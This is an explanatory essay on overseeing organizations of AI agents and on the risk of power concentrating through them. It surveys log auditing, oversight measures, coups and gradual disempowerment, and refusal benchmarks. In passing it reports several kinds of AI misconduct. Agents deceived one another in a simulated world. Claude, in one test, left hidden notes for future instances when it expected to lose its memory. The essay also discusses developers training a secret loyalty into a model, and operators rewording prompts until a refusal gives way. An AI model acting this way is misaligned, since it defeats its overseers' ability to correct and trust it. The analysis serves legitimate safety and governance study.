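Safety tests of a model usually examine how one agent responds to one request. In an organization, harm can result from several actions that each look reasonable, as in the AI consultancy whose specialists never considered the ethics of the whole plan. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the company that wrote the prompts, the vendor that runs some of the agents, and the customer who set the goal.

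Agents also produce far more than people can read. If a person could review one code change a minute, keeping up with Cursor's peak of about 1,000 changes a second would take about 60,000 reviewers. Akkil and colleagues add that reviewing every action would cancel the productivity agents are supposed to bring.

An operator can have another model read the logs, but that model's reports also need checking. Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for deception in the five worlds of Emergence World, then compared its findings with the ledger and other records.

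| Result of the check | Reports of deception |
| :- | :- |
| Confirmed | 39 |
| Part of an experiment that agents had declared | 11 |
| Wrong | 14 |
| Impossible to verify | 17 |
| Total | 81 |

Fewer than half of the reports turned out to describe ordinary deception. In some of the mistaken reports, the model flagged agents' true accounts of thefts and fires as fabricated. An operator that punished agents based on such reports would discourage them from reporting crimes. The check covered only what the model had flagged, so it can't show how much deception the model missed.

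Testing agents separately can overstate or understate how often they would break rules in a mixed group. In the mixed world, Grok agents broke fewer rules than they did among their own copies, while a Claude agent broke more. A test with a single agent also can't show how it would direct others, as one agent did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Akkil and colleagues want developers to test models in realistic mixtures. Their evidence supports running such tests more strongly than any particular prediction.

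### Comparing the options

Operators and regulators have several practical ways to oversee an organization of agents.

| Option | What it reveals | What it costs | Where it fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agent identifiers | Who answers for an agent | A registry, and checks by platforms and trading partners | The registered owner may be a company with no assets |
| Logs | What the agents did, and in what order | Some storage and a great deal of reading | Someone may alter the log, or nobody may read it |
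| Limits on spending and lifetime | Attempts to exceed the limits | Delays, and people's time to approve extensions | Some harm costs nothing, and successors can continue the work |
| Tests of whole systems | How the agents behave together | Computation, and access to every part of the system | The system changes after the test |

An identifier is useful only if it belongs to something that lasts. An instance may run for an hour, and a model may have a million copies working for different customers. An identifier for the operator or the organization would remain valid when the instance or model changed. Regulators would also have to decide how long a bad record should follow its holder. Hadfield and Koh note that with permanent records, too much business can go to the few agents with long, favourable histories. They cite a model by Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records,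 and cooperation always breaks down when players are long-lived but sometimes survives when their lives are of medium length.

Logs are more trustworthy when someone outside the organization holds a copy. They should also record how an agent reached a result, including which tools it used, because the same request can lead to different steps each time. Hoel and Aguirre would require AI systems to make decisions in a form that people can read in court. A readable explanation helps only if it is accurate, so a court would still need the logs to check it.

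Software can block any payment above a set amount without anyone having to work out what the agent intends. The organization also needs a spending limit of its own, because fifty agents that may each spend 200 dollars a day can together spend 70,000 dollars in a week. Spending limits do not stop an agent from doing other kinds of damage, such as deleting a customer's records.

A limit on an agent's lifetime is even weaker, because an organization that passes the first test of durability can replace its members. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test by Anthropic in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. To shut down an organization, people would have to stop its running agents, close its accounts and cut off access to its shared record.

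Testing a whole system gives the best indication of what an organization will do, but nobody can test every version. With ten roles and four models, there are more than a million ways (4¹⁰) to assign models to roles. Testers also need access to prompts, records and models that companies often treat as trade secrets. Monitoring the system after release could partly make up for these limits. In Emergence World, crime rates in the five towns had clearly diverged within the first week, although the researchers already knew how each run had ended when they pointed this out. An operator that switches to a new model or adds another company's agents has a different system and would need to test it again.

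## Concentration of power

An organization of agents that follows its owner's orders exactly can still do serious harm if those orders are harmful. An owner who employs people has to persuade them to carry out such orders, and sometimes they refuse.

### People as a check

Large undertakings have always needed many people. A government that wants to imprison its opponents needs clerks to draw up lists, police officers to make arrests and guards to staff the prisons. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn someone outside.

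In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Human discretion has also mattered in decisions about nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that sufficient human control was needed to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for the same kind of disobedience.

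If agents could do the work of clerks, officers and guards, a small group that controlled the agents would no longer need those people's consent. Society could lose one check on power this way, though courts, elections and rival states might still prevent anyone from seizing it. This scenario assumes agents capable of running a ministry or a police force, whereas Luna, the agent running a shop in San Francisco, lost track of its own attendance policy.

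### The chance that nobody refuses

If a plan needs 50 people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If agents take over most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 percent.

The agents might also refuse, but copies of one model are not independent. If 50 copies always respond the same way, they are no more of an obstacle than one copy.

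| Who has to cooperate | Chance that nobody refuses |
| :- | :- |
| 50 people | 8% |
| 5 people | 77% |
| 50 copies that respond alike, from a model that refuses 5% of such plans | 95% |
| 5 people and those 50 copies | 74% |

Shared behaviour could also strengthen the check. A model that refused 92 percent of such plans would block as many as the 50 people do, and every copy would have the same training.

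Real people don't act independently either. Leaders choose followers for their loyalty, and soldiers who see others refuse may become more willing to refuse. A refusal may also achieve little unless the person reports the plan. If only one refuser in five does so, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the 50 people reports it.

An operator can undo an agent's refusal more easily than a person's. Someone who refuses to join a plot still knows about it, whereas an operator can clear an agent's context window and try again. *The Artificial Self* observes that an AI whose conversation can be rolled back can't negotiate as a person can, because its objections give the other side information to use against an earlier version of it that doesn't remember the exchange.

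A model that refuses 92 percent of the time might still offer limited protection. If its answer depends on the wording, and each new wording has an independent 8 percent chance of success, an operator who tries ten has a 57 percent chance of finding one that works. The operator can then give that wording to every copy of the model. To prevent this, someone outside the operator's control would have to see the failed attempts.

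### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses it in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

The report describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users until the coup. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that plans, hacks or designs weapons better than anything their opponents have.

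*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

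If agents become cheaper and better at most of this work, each company has a reason to replace its staff with them, because a rival that does so can undercut it. Each government faces similar pressure from other governments. People may keep the right to vote and strike, but a strike is much less effective when the work continues without the strikers.

Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A strike that stops half of that work costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If agents then take over most production and taxes on people's work supply only 10 percent, the same strike costs 5 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

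Their account distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because incomes and public services might be improving at the same time.

A coup requires a person or group that wants power, and agents that obey them. Gradual disempowerment could happen through competition alone, even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Measures against one may therefore do nothing about the other. For example, an audit for secret loyalties could expose a plot, but it wouldn't stop many companies from separately replacing their employees with agents.

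*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This may not hold, because mass unemployment could reduce the demand that pays for AI development or lead voters to restrict AI while they still can.

Agents could also strengthen institutions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might improve record keeping and reduce corruption, and that much depends on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them. An agent that finds suspicious payments for an auditor adds to the auditor's power. If the government replaces the auditor with the agent, whoever controls the agent gains that power.

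### Who holds power in an organization of agents

People use "an AI" to mean several things. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, lists three: the weights, a single instance with its surrounding software, and a persona that many models share. None of these makes it easy to say who would make a deal with an AI, or what it means for an AI to have power. Variengien proposes looking instead at groups of instances that coordinate their actions, and treating them much like human organizations.

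On this view, five different models working on one plan might hold power together, but a million copies of one model answering unrelated questions don't, even though they share weights. In *Q&A*, an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), the philosopher Christian List says that to count as an agent, a group must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on them. A corporation can meet these conditions, but a crowd crossing a square doesn't.

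Even when a group of AI agents passes, the power may belong to someone else.

| Party | What it can decide | What limits it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The owner | The purpose, the budget and who gets the profit | It may depend on one model and one cloud provider |
| The model's developer | How every copy tends to behave, and whether to withdraw the model | The owner may be able to switch models or run downloadable weights |
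| The supplier of computation | Whether the agents keep running | It can stop the work more easily than direct it |
| The agents | How to pursue the goal, and what to report | Others can replace them or shut them down |

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An owner who can read only one in a thousand of the agents' decisions keeps formal authority over all of them, but the agents have real authority over most, at least until a result looks wrong enough for the owner to intervene. If the developer has trained a secret loyalty into the model, the developer holds some of that real authority without the owner's knowledge.

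*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. This would connect the AIs' actions to human owners, but the structure alone wouldn't show the owners what the AIs were doing.

Anyone who attempts a coup with AI faces the same problem. According to a reply in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators didn't intend, would then have an opportunity to take power for itself.

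Variengien adds that much depends on what AIs come to regard as themselves. Rival companies remain rivals if instances identify with the company they work for, but agents on opposite sides of a contract might favour each other if they identify with every copy of their model. *The Artificial Self* describes AIs' current self-models as often incoherent and unstable, and argues that people can still influence which ones they adopt. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models showed little sign of such loyalty and usually defected against their own copies in games played once.

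### Training agents to refuse

Developers could train agents to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as some soldiers and officials do. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

*PowerBench* (2026) tested how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests that would empower the user, 14.5 percent of those that would disempower someone else, and 23.6 percent of those that would do both (power grabs). The rate for power grabs is 6 points higher than the other two rates combined, so the models seem to treat a power grab as worse than the sum of its parts.

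They refused more often when a whole society stood to lose power. Even so, an average of 23.6 percent is far below the 92 percent in the example with 50 people. The comparison is rough because *PowerBench* covers many requests less extreme than a coup.

Models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. Models that refused more power grabs also tended to refuse more of everything else, including control requests. An operator who wants agents that seldom refuse ordinary work may therefore unintentionally choose a model that also seldom refuses power grabs. Someone planning an abuse could choose the same model deliberately, or work around the agents that object, as the consultancies studied by Shen and colleagues sometimes did. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* found that manager agents' treatment of subordinates that refused varied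 by the manager's developer, and that Anthropic's models made no threats.

Tests of how models respond to authoritarian requests mostly measure what an ordinary user can obtain. Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026) acknowledges that it can't show what people inside a government or an AI company could do with special access. Insiders who can retrain a model could make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

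Refusal can also protect people who hold power illegitimately. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4 percent of these requests. They engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5 percent of cases, but tended to decline anyway. An agent trained this way might refuse to help plan a coup, but if the coup succeeded, it might also refuse to help a journalist get around the new censorship rules.

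Governments can influence which requests models refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests whether refusals follow the pattern of authoritarian information control. It uses 96 requests adapted from Hall, in categories such as military coups, press censorship and surveillance. Training can make agents inclined to refuse, but someone still has to decide which authorities they should refuse.

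### Rivals, specialists and internal costs

Competing organizations can limit each other's power. If one company's agents try to take control of a network, another company's agents may detect it, and customers can leave a supplier they no longer trust. This protection is weaker if the rivals rent the same model, because a secret loyalty or fault in that model could affect all of them.

Competition also has opposite effects on the two dangers. It makes a coup harder because other organizations can resist. But it speeds up gradual disempowerment, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. An agreement between rivals to keep people in certain jobs could slow this, although antitrust law might treat it as collusion.

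The arguments that agents favour small specialists over large firms are only partly reassuring, because a thousand separate companies could still depend on the same developer and platform.

Difficulty coordinating its members can stop an organization from growing, but a group doesn't have to be large to take power. A plan that once needed 5,000 people may need only a few people and several hundred agents. Coordination problems protect society only if they remain severe for a group of that size.

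### When unreliability protects

The weaknesses of agent organizations make a seizure of power less likely to succeed. Agents forget instructions, misread messages and give up too early. If a plan has 50 necessary steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance of completing it is about 8 percent, the same as the chance that all 50 people comply in the earlier example.

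Unreliable agents would be just as likely to fail at paying pensions or supplying a hospital, if that also took 50 steps. The protection that unreliability provides also weakens as agents improve. If each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, the chance of completing the 50-step plan rises to 78 percent. Every customer wants more reliable agents, so developers have a strong commercial reason to build them.

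People can choose which orders to refuse. An official may process pensions reliably for 30 years and still refuse to falsify an election result. To provide the same check on power, AI agents would need to do ordinary work reliably and refuse abusive orders just as reliably. *PowerBench* suggests that current models don't distinguish the two well, since models that refuse more abusive orders also tend to refuse more ordinary work.

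Some limits can apply only to certain actions without depending on an agent's judgement. For example, a company can require two people from different departments to approve any change to its agents' basic instructions. This rule slows those changes but does not affect daily work. It fails if both people answer to the same chief executive, or if the agents can make the change themselves.

### Large firms, market power and political control

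Large firms, market power and political control can each occur without the others, although writers often treat them as stages of one process. A large firm may face strong competitors, and a small firm may have market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, because it owns the only patent on a drug. Officers who stage a coup may gain political control without owning a business.

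The main evidence on large firms is the growth of the biggest American retailers, and most of that growth came before AI agents. Groups of thousands of agents have completed single projects, but that is much easier than running a large company for years.

More recent evidence points to concentration among AI suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The figure alone doesn't establish market power, because three suppliers can still compete hard on price. Establishing market power would require evidence that prices stayed well above costs or that customers couldn't switch.

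The argument that AI could concentrate political control rests mainly on history and on reasoning about future systems. Evidence from countries that live on oil revenue suggests that governments become less responsive to citizens when they need their taxes less, although these countries differ from others in many ways. Failed coups show that soldiers can help stop a takeover by refusing to obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator could use an automated army and police force to suppress any uprising, and treats this separately from economic concentration. In tests, models sometimes comply with requests to shift power, but these tests don't show that anyone could take over a country with their help.

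Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting such disempowerment should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail.

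Spreading power widely has risks too. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* objects that the constitution focuses on the dangers of centralization and largely dismisses those of decentralization, such as states too weak to act and groups unable to cooperate. A government with no power to make companies shut down a dangerous organization of agents is unlikely to become a dictatorship by abusing such power, but it also can't protect its citizens from that organization.
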